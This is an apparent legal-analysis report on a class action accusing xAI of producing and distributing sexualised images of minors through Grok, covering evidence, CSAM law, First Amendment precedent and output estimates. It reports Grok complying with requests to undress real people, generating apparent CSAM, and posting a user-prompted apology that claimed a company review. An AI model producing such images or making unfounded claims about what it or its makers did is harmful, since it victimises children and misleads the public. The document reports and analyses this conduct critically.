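The name of the app would be the most useful fact. The police presumably know it, and Apple or Google should have a record of what the friend installed if he used their stores. Both companies are American and must answer a subpoena. The app's seller may be harder to reach if it is abroad, as the plaintiffs suspect such middlemen generally are.

With the name, the lawyers could ask xAI for its contracts and billing records. A record that the app's owner paid xAI before December 2025 would answer the objection about dates. If xAI had no such customer, it would still have to rule out resellers.

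Logs of individual requests would be better evidence still, but they may be gone. xAI has told developers that it ordinarily deletes API requests and results after 30 days. On that schedule, anything the friend made by 6 December would have been deleted by early January, ten weeks before the plaintiffs sued. If xAI kept copies of its output, it could compare them with the digital identifiers of the plaintiffs' files in NCMEC's database. A match would be strong evidence, but the lack of one would mean less, because the app may have resized or compressed the pictures, which changes the identifier.

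The files themselves may help identify the model. Many image generators write a note of their origin into the file, and researchers have found faint statistical patterns that can distinguish one model's output from another's. The originals on the friend's phone would be more useful than copies from Telegram or Discord, because such services often compress pictures and strip out the notes. Experts would probably have to examine the originals under police or court control, since possessing CSAM is a crime.

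xAI might be able to clear itself with its own logs, but Stability AI has no logs of what its model generates on other people's computers. Evidence for or against Stability AI has to come from the phone, the files or the app's owner, who may have deleted everything after the arrest.

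## When an AI-altered photograph of a child is illegal

To win under Masha's Law, the plaintiffs would have to show that the pictures meet the federal definition of CSAM, in addition to proving whose model made them. A fake nude of a teenager does not automatically meet that definition. The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits how broadly Congress can define CSAM.

### The federal definition

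The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* (18 U.S.C. § 2256) covers pictures and videos of "sexually explicit conduct" that fit at least one of three descriptions.

| Paragraph | What it covers | Does it fit the plaintiffs' pictures? |
|---|---|---|
| 8(A) | A picture whose making involved a real minor engaging in the conduct | No, because the plaintiffs did not do what the pictures show |
| 8(B) | A digital picture that an ordinary viewer would take for a real minor engaging in the conduct | Possibly, but it is open to constitutional attack |
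| 8(C) | A picture created, adapted or modified so that an "identifiable minor" appears to engage in the conduct | Yes, if what they show counts as sexually explicit |

Lawyers call images covered by 8(C) morphed images. An identifiable minor is someone who was under 18 when the image was made or altered, or when the photograph used in it was taken. The person must also be recognisable as an actual person by their face, likeness or another feature, such as a birthmark, but the law does not require proof of who they are.

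The *Class Action Complaint* quotes all three paragraphs but bases its argument on 8(C), which has three advantages for the plaintiffs. It does not require that a child was abused on camera. Someone accused of distributing or possessing an 8(B) picture can defend themselves by showing that no actual minor was used to make it, but Congress withheld that defence for the morphed images covered by 8(C). And the production offence in count I applies only to "an adapted or modified depiction of an identifiable minor".

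The plaintiffs' lawyers describe a generated picture as wholly new and the model's creation, which could cause them a small problem. Paragraph 8(C) includes pictures "created" to show an identifiable minor, but the production offence refers only to adapted or modified ones. xAI could quote the lawyers' description and argue that a new picture is not a modified one. A judge would probably reject that argument, because a user who uploads a girl's photograph and gets back a version with the same face has modified it in the ordinary sense of the word. Still, the lawyers would do better to drop the claim that the picture is wholly new.

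### Why the complaint stresses poses

"Sexually explicit conduct" means any of several sexual acts, actual or simulated, or the "lascivious exhibition of the anus, genitals, or pubic area". The lawyers rely on lascivious exhibition for the Tennessee pictures. The list of body parts does not include breasts, so the complaint keeps a picture that shows Jane Doe 1 topless separate from the ones it calls CSAM.

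Nudity is not enough either. The Supreme Court has held that nudity "without more" is protected expression, and a family snapshot of a child in the bath is presumably legal. To decide whether a picture goes further, courts usually start with six questions from *United States v. Dost* (1986), a California case. Judge Pregerson (2013), in *Shoemaker v. Taylor*, lists them:

1. Is the focal point the child's genitals or pubic area?
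2. Is the setting sexually suggestive?
3. Is the pose unnatural, or the clothing inappropriate for the child's age?
4. Is the child clothed, partly clothed or nude?
5. Does the picture suggest sexual coyness or willingness?
6. Does the picture seem designed to elicit a sexual response in the viewer?

A picture need not meet all six factors, and others can count. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the court in San Jose, calls these six a starting point and treats lasciviousness as a question of fact that ordinary people can answer.

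The plaintiffs' lawyers seem to have drafted the complaint with this list in mind. For each Tennessee plaintiff, they allege that her body was posed in a sexual way that was unnatural for the setting of the original photograph, and that the only purpose was to elicit a sexual response. If Grok had only removed the clothes, xAI could argue that the image showed just nudity.

The complaint gives more factual support for Doe 1's allegations than for those of Does 2 and 3. Doe 1 saw her files, and the complaint describes changed poses. For Does 2 and 3, it reports only that police told their families the pictures had been altered to show them without clothes. It claims that their poses were changed only in a paragraph of legal argument, in almost the same words for each of them. The lawyers may know more than they wrote, but a judge who separates facts from conclusions could notice that the facts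 supporting this claim are missing.

### When the maker's purpose matters more than the pose

In the Ninth Circuit, the plaintiffs may not need to show that the AI changed the poses, because that court held in *United States v. Wiegand* (1987) that lasciviousness is a characteristic of the exhibition the photographer sets up, not of the child.

It applied the same idea to hidden cameras in *United States v. Boam* (2023) and again in November 2025 in *United States v. Hutton*, which the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) reprints. Robert Hutton had secretly filmed his 14-year-old stepdaughter in the bathroom. She was doing nothing sexual, but Judge Ryan Nelson upheld the conviction because of her nudity, the camera's focus and Hutton's purpose. The trial judge had inferred that purpose from where Hutton put the camera, how he edited the clips, what he named the files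 and his history of sexual interest in children.

By that reasoning, a nudified photograph probably qualifies as CSAM even if the girl's pose is unchanged, because somebody deliberately added the nudity and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for doing so.

Doe 1's friend allegedly traded the files for sexual images of other minors, which is further evidence of purpose, but the plaintiffs should not rely on it too heavily. In *Shoemaker*, the prosecutor told the jury that innocent nudes became CSAM when the defendant put them on a pornographic website. The Ninth Circuit called this an error because the context in which someone displays a picture cannot be the main reason for treating it as CSAM.

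Hutton had the sexual purpose and also chose the framing, whereas the user of an image generator has the purpose but the model determines much of the framing. The user's purpose is probably enough to make the picture CSAM. Whether xAI knew about the picture is a separate question.

Other judges think the Ninth Circuit's approach is too broad. In *United States v. Hillie* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that the child, or someone or something else in the picture, must display sexual desire or an inclination towards sexual activity. Judge Susan Graber agreed with the result in *Hutton* but wrote that courts had drifted far from the text of the production statute and suggested that Congress clarify it.

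Hutton asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, and the Court's docket sheet, *Robert Wayne Hutton, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), lists his petition for the justices' conference of 25 June 2026. No ruling since then appears to have changed the Ninth Circuit's rule. Appeals courts are still upholding convictions for secret filming. On 5 November, Judge Carson (2026), writing for the Tenth Circuit in *United States of America v. Brett Morgan*, upheld the conviction of a man who had filmed five girls, mostly while they were nude. But if the narrower reading ever prevailed, whether a nudified picture was CSAM could depend on whether the pose had been changed, so the lawyers have good reason to allege changed poses now.

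### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment limits civil damages for speech as well as criminal punishment, so xAI could raise it as a defense to the Masha's Law claims. It protects most pictures, even offensive ones, so the plaintiffs need the images in this case to fall within an exception.

One exception is obscenity. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), material is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious value. But the Supreme Court had already held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may keep obscene material at home.

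The Court created a separate exception for CSAM in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), holding that states may ban such material whether or not it is obscene. Making it abuses a child, and the resulting permanent record harms the child further as it circulates. Sales also give people a financial motive for more abuse, and the material has almost no value. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court added that states may ban possession even at home, to destroy the market.

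In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court refused to extend this reasoning to pictures made without any real child. It struck down an earlier version of paragraph 8(B), which covered any picture that "appears to be" of a minor. The government had argued that such pictures help abusers seduce children, encourage paedophiles and make real CSAM harder to prosecute. The Court held that none of these arguments justified banning speech whose production had no victim.

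Congress responded in 2003 by replacing "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" and narrowing the definition of the sexual conduct that 8(B) covers. But 8(B) can still apply to a picture of a child who does not exist, so the constitutional objection remains.

Nobody in the 2002 case challenged paragraph 8(C), and the Court did not rule on it. The Court did say that morphed images "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to the material in *Ferber*.

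### How courts have treated morphed images

Several federal appeals courts have since taken up that remark. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), a man had put the faces of minors on the bodies of adult women. The Second Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect the pictures because using a girl's face risks harming her psychologically and damaging her reputation. The Fifth Circuit reached the same result in *United States v. Mecham* (2020), where a man had used his grandchildren's faces.

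The Eighth Circuit reasoned differently in a case about a man who sent his half-sister a morphed image of herself. It upheld the law as serving a compelling interest in protecting children. The ABA Journal's *8th Circuit rejects argument to dismiss federal child pornography indictment* reports that the court said the law could serve that interest "regardless of the image's verisimilitude". That would help the plaintiffs if xAI argued that some of the pictures were obviously fake.

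*Doe v. Boland* (2012) is the closest precedent, because it was a civil suit under Masha's Law. Dean Boland, a lawyer who testified as an expert for criminal defendants, had altered stock photographs of two girls to demonstrate in court how hard it was to tell real CSAM from fakes. The Sixth Circuit upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl. According to a Department of Justice brief, the questions at the Supreme Court were whether the girls could recover damages and whether treating morphed images as child pornography violates the First Amendment. The justices declined to hear the case.

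The best argument on the other side comes from *United States v. Stevens* (2010), where the Supreme Court called *Ferber* a special case because the market for CSAM was tied to the underlying abuse of children. Making a morphed image need not involve such abuse. New Hampshire's highest court had accepted a similar argument in *State v. Zidel* (2008), holding that a man could not be punished for merely possessing pictures of girls' faces on adult bodies.

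But *Ferber* also addressed the harm of circulation, and a recognisable girl suffers that harm whether or not the body is hers. This argument is more convincing for files people trade than for files one person keeps. The plaintiffs accuse xAI of distribution as well as possession, so the stronger form of the argument applies to most of their case. *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (Jason, 2025) proposes an approach based on human dignity, which would depend less on whether anyone abused a child to make the picture.

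The images in *Hotaling* used the bodies of real adults, while an AI generator invents the body. The court's reasoning should still apply, because the court relied on the use of real children's faces.

### What the Ninth Circuit has decided

The Ninth Circuit has not directly decided whether the First Amendment protects morphed images. The plaintiffs cite *Shoemaker*, but that case does not fully settle the question.

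Stephen Shoemaker owned adult websites, and a California jury convicted him over eight pictures, two of which he said were morphed. After losing in the state courts, he asked the federal courts for habeas corpus, a limited review of his conviction. To win on the morphed pictures, he had to show that the state courts had contradicted or unreasonably applied clearly established Supreme Court law. The federal courts rejected his claim because the Supreme Court had never held that morphed images were protected, but they did not hold that such images are unprotected.

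Pregerson's opinion nevertheless leaves little doubt that the panel leaned toward treating morphed images as unprotected speech. It describes them as records of "the harmful sexual exploitation of children" and draws on *Hotaling*, *Boland* and an earlier Eighth Circuit case. No later Ninth Circuit decision appears to have settled the question. *Boam* and *Hutton* concerned real recordings, so they help define "lascivious" but do not decide how the First Amendment applies to altered photographs.

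The judge in San Jose is therefore free to reach an independent conclusion. But xAI seems unlikely to win on this point, because it would have to persuade the judge to depart from the Second, Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits and from the reasoning of the Ninth Circuit panel.

### An invented child: the Anderegg case

The law is much less settled when the child does not exist. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, used Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of sexual images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. The prosecutors concede that none of the charged images shows an actual child. They charged him under 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, which Congress passed in 2003 to cover obscene pictures of minors, including minors who do not exist.

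The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, in an opinion by Judge Lee (2026). The court held that *Stanley* protected what Anderegg kept at home, and that the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002 the government's reasons for an exception. It had misgivings about applying such an old decision to modern image generators but considered itself bound by it. The appeal did not affect the charges of producing the images, distributing them and transferring them to a minor.

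xAI can take little from this decision. The Seventh Circuit noted that the Supreme Court had distinguished morphed images from wholly virtual ones, and a company that sends pictures to customers is not a person looking at them at home.

The case may still lead to a change in the law. Lee and a colleague asked the Supreme Court for guidance in a separate opinion, reprinted in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). They noted that a major training dataset had contained CSAM, so demand for AI images might increase demand for real abuse material to train models on. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford scholar, argues that the government may be able to ban even a picture of an invented child if the model's training data included real abuse images. That theory could matter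 for Stability AI's early models, but it would be hard to apply to a developer that keeps its training data secret.

If the child in an image is invented, no recognisable person could join the proposed class in the Tennessee case. Masha's Law also does not allow suits over violations of § 1466A.

### Bikinis, neutral nudes and adult victims

A picture that puts a child in an ordinary bikini is usually not CSAM, because it does not lasciviously exhibit the genitals or pubic area. But Congress stated in a 1994 declaration, printed in the U.S. Code's *Certain activities relating to material*, that an "exhibition" need not involve nudity or even outlines visible through clothing. A swimsuit picture with a sexual pose and a tight focus on the genital area could therefore qualify.

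The complaint relies partly on the many bikini pictures that Grok made around New Year 2026. Some of these reportedly went well beyond ordinary swimwear, but the plaintiffs' lawyers use "CSAM" loosely when they apply it to the whole episode. Their proposed class is also wider than the statute because it includes anyone whose childhood photograph Grok "sexualized", so some members might have no claim under Masha's Law.

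A full nude in a neutral pose is harder to classify. A real photograph from a family album is probably protected. If somebody used software to undress a girl in a school portrait, the Ninth Circuit's emphasis on purpose strongly suggests that the picture is not protected, and the nudity is also plainly out of place in that setting. Under the narrower reading in *Hillie*, the same picture might be legal. This uncertainty matters most for Does 2 and 3, because the complaint gives the least detail about what their pictures show.

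Jane Doe 4 is an adult now, but she still counts as an identifiable minor because the definition includes a person "whose image as a minor" was used to make the picture. If her stepfather had instead altered a photograph of her as an adult to make her look like a child, she would not meet the definition, even if the result looked the same.

xAI could still test her claim in two ways. It could argue that the morphed-image cases protect children and that she is no longer one. This is a weak argument, because the pictures falsely show her being abused as a child and harm her now. A more practical objection concerns the number of files. She must be recognisable in each of the roughly 7,000 that she wants to count. An image generator can alter a face slightly every time, so some of the files may not qualify.

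### The Take It Down Act and the DEFIANCE Act

The Take It Down Act, a newer federal law that President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, seems at first to fit the case better. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. If the image shows a minor, publishing it is a crime only if the publisher intends to humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The law doesn't require the image to be lascivious, so it can cover a nude in a neutral pose. It also covers topless pictures.

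However, victims cannot sue under the Take It Down Act. Prosecutors enforce its criminal part, and Masha's Law does not list the new crime among those that support a civil claim. The Act also punishes publishing an image, not generating one. A separate part requires online platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, but the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the Tennessee plaintiffs sued before that deadline. Their complaint mentions "Take It Down" protocols only as one of the industry's standard safeguards.

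The DEFIANCE Act would let people shown in sexual deepfakes sue those who knowingly share them or make them in order to share them. In ordinary cases, victims could claim a flat $150,000 in damages. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in January 2026, during the uproar over Grok, but it still needed approval from the House of Representatives and does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

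Even if the bill passes, it may not help these plaintiffs, because courts presume that a law creating new liability does not apply to earlier conduct unless Congress clearly says so. If someone alters a girl's picture after the law takes effect, she could sue without proving that the image was lascivious.

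## What was known about Grok's sexual images of minors, and when

The plaintiffs' federal claims require that xAI acted knowingly, while the negligence claims depend on what a careful company would have foreseen. A company can know that its image generator is able to produce CSAM without knowing that it is doing so. So far there is no public evidence that anyone at xAI knew about the Tennessee pictures before the police did.

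The dates of the images matter because what xAI learned in January 2026 does not show what it knew the previous autumn. The lawyers say the Tennessee pictures were made between 28 July 2025 and the arrest in late December. At least one picture of Jane Doe 1 used a photograph from that September, and one of Doe 2 used a photograph from that autumn, so the friend who made them must have done so fairly late in the period. News reports do not give dates for the images of Does 4 and 5, which other men are accused of making in two separate cases. If those men made any of them after the first days of January 2026, xAI would already have had a warning from the public uproar over Grok.

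### Spring and summer 2025

The earliest evidence comes from more than half a dozen former employees of X or xAI, whom Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation. In spring 2025, xAI asked the staff who label Grok's output to sign a waiver accepting work with sexual material. The company had previously told several teams to skip such material so that Grok would not learn to make it, but it had changed that rule by summer. One person who worked with the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone from that spring onwards, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

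Two people also told the reporters that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and in messages, that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children. This may be the plaintiffs' most useful evidence, because the reported warnings were about images of children and went to management. But the sources are anonymous, and the published account does not date the warnings. The managers also worked for X. Although X and xAI had combined in March 2025, the safety teams struggled to find out which xAI team to contact, so xAI could argue that the warnings never reached the people who built the image generator. If the messages exist, discovery should produce them, with dates and recipients.

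On 14 July 2025 Musk announced "companions" for Grok, including Ani, an animated female character that users could talk to. Within two days the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US group that campaigns against pornography, warned that, after minimal testing, the character had described itself as a child and then moved on to sexual scenarios. The *Class Action Complaint* cites this warning. xAI could have learned from it that its safeguards on sex and children were poor, but not that Grok would alter a photograph of a real girl, because the warning was about conversations with a fictional character and came before Grok Imagine was released.

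The plaintiffs also cite Musk's promotion of "spicy" content. On 3 August he posted a video of a nearly nude woman to advertise Grok Imagine. Eight days later he defended the spicy mode by comparing it to the contest between the VHS and Betamax videotape formats. He was apparently referring to the wider availability of pornography on VHS, which won. In November, Grok's account posted directions for turning on explicit content.

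These posts are good evidence that xAI deliberately offered sexual content for commercial reasons, but not that it wanted sexual images of children, and pornography featuring adults is generally legal. To fill this gap, the lawyers allege on information and belief that an image model trained on pictures of children cannot be stopped from applying what it has learned about adult bodies to them, and that Musk and other decision-makers knew this. The technical point is largely right, but "cannot be stopped" is too strong because a developer can block requests and check results, however imperfectly. The lawyers cite no document or statement showing that Musk had considered the problem.

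Early press reports differed on how well Grok's restrictions worked. PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported on 5 August that users were finding it slightly tricky to generate nudity, and that Grok Imagine seemed to have some extra restrictions for real people. The same month, The Verge reported that the spicy mode had produced nude deepfakes of Taylor Swift for a user who had not asked for them. From then on, xAI had public notice that its restrictions did not reliably protect real adults.

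### What xAI's workers told Business Insider

The strongest published warning about children came on 21 September 2025, when Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* reported that some xAI workers said they had encountered AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*, the reporters interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, 12 of whom described dealing with sexually explicit material, including requests for CSAM. Users had asked for pornographic pictures of children and for stories that put minors in sexual situations. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* adds that, according to staff, Grok sometimes produced CSAM in response. It also says workers were supposed to flag and quarantine such material and tell their managers.

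If that is accurate, xAI had internal records of CSAM from Grok before Doe 1's friend made at least some of the Tennessee pictures. After the article was published, xAI could hardly say that nobody had raised the problem. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford scholar, told Business Insider that a company without a hard line on unpleasant content would face "a more complex problem with more gray areas".

The workers' accounts do not show how often Grok produced pictures rather than text, or whether any of the pictures were altered photographs of real children, as the Tennessee ones allegedly were. Because the workers were reviewing what people did with Grok itself, they may have seen nothing from outside apps like the one the friend allegedly used.

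### The instructions xAI published in November

On 6 November 2025, xAI published system prompts for Grok 4, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user types anything. They included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that the words "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. xAI has also published a safety prompt instructing Grok not to create or distribute child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even if it is fictional.

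The ban on CSAM helps xAI show that it did not want such images, but it also helps the plaintiffs because it shows that xAI had thought of them. The "good intent" instruction is more damaging because it told Grok to give users the benefit of the doubt when the subject's age was unclear. xAI may have had an innocent reason, since people often call adult women girls and refusing every such request would irritate users. But the risk was easy to see. In Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, a researcher named Georges, whose team at AetherLab had tested xAI's systems, warned that a request that looks normal "can still produce an image that crosses the line".

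The lawyers have not yet connected these instructions to the Tennessee pictures. xAI wrote the instructions for a chatbot, and the complaint does not show that they also applied to Grok Imagine. An outside app would normally supply its own instructions.

### The wave of edited photographs on X

By the end of December 2025, xAI's editing tools were open to everyone on X. Users were publicly asking Grok to undress women and children, and Grok's account was posting the results as replies. The Tennessee police made their arrest at about the same time, so nearly everything known about these public requests dates from after the friend made his pictures and can't show what xAI knew when he made them.

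The number of images Grok posted rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

The plaintiffs treat some of the account's posts as acknowledgements. One of these apologised for a sexualised picture, posted on 28 December, of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. But Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that a user had prompted Grok to write the apology and that xAI had not posted it. The apology claimed that xAI was reviewing the matter, but a chatbot can write that whether or not it is true, so the post is almost no evidence of what the company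 knew. A reply from Parsa Tajik, a member of xAI's technical staff, is much better evidence. On 1 January, he answered a user who had pointed out that Grok could put children in bikinis, so at least one employee knew by then.

### How many images showed children

Researchers and journalists soon tried to measure Grok's output. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the European non-profit AI Forensics, was the first large analysis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, followed with the most widely quoted estimate. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, produced an hourly count, reported in a Bloomberg article that The Star reprinted as *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). All three examined what Grok posted publicly on X. For WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X*, Bouchaud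 also reviewed files from Grok Imagine, which are private unless a user shares the link.

| Who measured | Sample | Method | Age criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images on X, 25 December to 1 January | Google's Gemini model, then a check by hand | Appears 18 or younger | 2% met the age criterion; 30 of those images showed minimal or transparent clothing |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 random images out of about 4.6 million on X, 29 December to 8 January | OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with human review of apparent minors | Appears to be a child | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million; 0.5% sexualised images of children, or about 23,000 |
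| New York Times | 525,000 images on X, 1 to 7 January | Two AI models, with some results checked by hand | None | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Genevieve Oh | Images on X over 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Not described in the article | None | About 6,700 sexualised or nudified images an hour |
| Bouchaud, for WIRED | About 800 Grok Imagine files, archived since August 2025 | Researcher's review | Appears very young | Just under 10% flagged as apparent CSAM |

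The plaintiffs' lawyers write that the Center reviewed 200,000 images, but its results table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, gives 20,000. The Center's calculation confirms the smaller number. It found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and multiplied by about 231, the number of images on X for each one it had examined, to reach 23,338. Overstating the sample size makes this estimate look more reliable than it is. Because it is based on only 101 images, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone, even if every image in the sample was classified correctly.

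The bigger problem is that the Center's definition of "sexualised" included realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. An ordinary bikini picture of a child could therefore be among the 23,000 without being CSAM under federal law. The Center also did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real children from pictures of children who do not exist. Some of the images did begin as real photographs, including a selfie that a child had taken before school. The 23,000 figure is therefore not a count of illegal images or an estimate of how many people could join the Tennessee plaintiffs' class. The Center separately estimated that there were about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, according to Red Hot Cyber.

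AI Forensics' 2% is even easier to misread. A footnote in its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) explains that the figure covers everyone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. It therefore includes people who looked exactly 18, who are legally adults, although the same brief describes the whole group as "under 18". Two per cent of 20,000 is about 400 images, and the hand check found 30 in which young women or girls wore minimal or transparent clothing. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the Center's rate for sexualised children. The gap is not surprising, since the Center also counted poses and most of its period fell in January, after the trend had taken off. Even the lower rate would mean about 7,000 images if it held for all 4.6 million, though AI Forensics did not claim that its collection was representative.

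Both organisations relied on an AI model to judge age from appearance. Such a model can mistake a young-looking adult for a child or a 16-year-old girl for a 20-year-old, and the second error matters more in a case about high-school students. Federal law depends on the person's actual age, which a researcher usually cannot tell from a stranger's picture.

Oh's hourly figure doesn't show how many images depicted minors, so it is useful mainly as a check on the overall scale. The Times estimate is equivalent to roughly 8,300 images an hour and the Center's to about 11,400, so the three counts are within a factor of two of each other, despite using different methods and periods. They differ more on the share of Grok's pictures that was sexualised, which Oh put at 85%. Oh also found that the five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 new images an hour.

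### The files from Grok Imagine

The Imagine files are more relevant to the Tennessee case than anything on X because they came from the generator the plaintiffs blame and date back to August 2025. Bouchaud started with about 1,200 archived links, of which around 800 still led to a picture or video. Slightly under 10% of those, or nearly 80 files, appeared to contain CSAM, according to Bouchaud's account cited in the March complaint. Bouchaud described some as showing photorealistic, very young people engaged in sexual activity.

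This collection does not establish that a tenth of Grok Imagine's output was CSAM, because it includes only files whose links users had shared and somebody had archived, and people who share links to explicit material are not typical users. WIRED was more cautious than the lawyers are, saying that the generator "may" have been used to make sexualised videos of apparent minors. It is also unclear whether any of the files showed a real child.

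If the dates on the archived copies show that some of the flagged files were from August or September, Grok Imagine was producing such material while the friend was allegedly making his pictures. The plaintiffs would still need evidence that somebody at xAI had seen the files, or that the company's systems had detected them. The archive itself was not a warning to xAI before WIRED published its article on 7 January 2026.

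A day later, The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reported that analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that assesses reports of CSAM, had found imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 that they considered criminal under UK law and that appeared to come from Grok Imagine. This was stronger evidence about legality than the researchers' counts of images on X, because the analysts were applying a legal standard. The evidence about the source is less certain, because it came from forum users who boasted of using Grok and may have been lying or mistaken.

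### Later in 2026

AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's pictures on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from around half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Its researchers also reviewed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January, according to Euronews (2026). Most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The researchers suspected that some of it showed minors and reported that material to the French authorities. They did not explain how they chose the conversations, so the review cannot show how common such images were.

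Since then, other writers have mostly repeated the January estimates. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a June study of AI-generated nudes on the message board 4chan, cites the Center's figure of 23,000, but its own measurements come from 4chan. *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) concluded that xAI had launched the image tool without proper safeguards. The investigation took its figures on Grok's output from outside estimates, including the Center's, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*. A jury might hear the number 23,000 from several respectable sources and assume that each had checked it.

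In June, researchers told WIRED that newer filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, but that Grok Imagine was still producing explicit videos of apparently invented women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. No study since January appears to have measured how often Grok makes sexual images of minors.

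### What Musk and xAI said

The company first responded by blaming users. On 3 January, X's safety account promised to remove illegal material, suspend accounts and work with the police, and Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* notes that the safety account did not apologise for what Grok could do. Both statements imply that people could make illegal content with Grok, so from that date xAI would find it hard to deny knowing of the risk. On 2 January, Musk had replied "Poor Grok" with a laughing emoji to users discussing the bikini pictures. xAI answered journalists' requests for comment with an automated message reading "Legacy Media Lies".

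On 14 January, Musk wrote that he knew of no naked pictures of minors made by Grok: "Literally zero." Siddiqui and colleagues quote him as saying that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He acknowledged that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, and said the company would fix any such bug immediately.

Musk's "literally zero" statement concerns only his own awareness of naked images. The company could have known of such images through other employees. The bikini pictures that the Center and AI Forensics found do not contradict his statement, but a picture can be CSAM without showing a naked child.

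Even so, Musk's statement is hard to reconcile with what was already public. A week earlier, WIRED had reported apparent sexual videos of minors on Grok's own website, and the Internet Watch Foundation had then described topless images of girls. Almost four months before the statement, Business Insider had reported that xAI workers had encountered AI-generated CSAM. Musk may not have read or believed these reports, but xAI's staff had good reason to check. The claim about hacking is also doubtful, at least for X, where AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough.

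According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, X and xAI have since disputed its preliminary findings and said that child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had no place on their platforms. In discovery, the Tennessee plaintiffs could ask for the material that xAI's workers say they flagged in 2025, and ask Musk under oath when he first heard about it.

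## The federal claims of production, distribution, possession and trafficking

Counts I to III accuse xAI of crimes, though no US prosecutor is known to have charged it with them. The plaintiffs can sue under Masha's Law, which covers anyone who, "while a minor, was a victim" of one of the crimes it lists and suffered personal injury as a result. The list includes § 2252A of the federal criminal code, which covers the production, distribution and possession of CSAM. The plaintiffs must show every element of the crime, including what the company knew, but they need to show only that a violation is more likely than not. A prosecutor would have to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

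| Count | Crime | What the lawyers say xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| I | Knowingly producing a modified picture of an identifiable minor with intent to distribute it, or distributing it | Altered the photograph in order to send the result to a customer |
| II | Knowingly distributing CSAM | Sent the finished file over the internet |
| III | Knowingly possessing CSAM | Held the file on its servers before sending it |

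### Making, sending and holding a file

Federal law defines "producing" to include "manufacturing", which fairly describes what an image generator does. The *Class Action Complaint* alleges that the photographs were lawful when they reached xAI's servers and became CSAM only there. If so, xAI did more than distribute illegal images made by someone else.

xAI could reply that the user produced the picture and the company only supplied the tool. Copyright law offers some support. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that when cable customers recorded programmes on the company's machines, the customers made the copies. But a recorder copies a programme that already exists, whereas Grok adds a body that was not in the photograph.

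Intent to distribute is easier to show, because xAI's software sends finished pictures to whoever asked for them. It probably doesn't matter that no employee sends them by hand. In *United States v. Shaffer* (2007), a man had left CSAM in a folder that other people could copy from online. The Tenth Circuit compared him to the owner of a self-service petrol station, who sells petrol without touching the pump. The Ninth Circuit took the same approach in *United States v. Budziak* (2012). But a station owner knows what he is selling, whereas xAI's servers held no sexual picture of Jane Doe 1 until someone asked for one.

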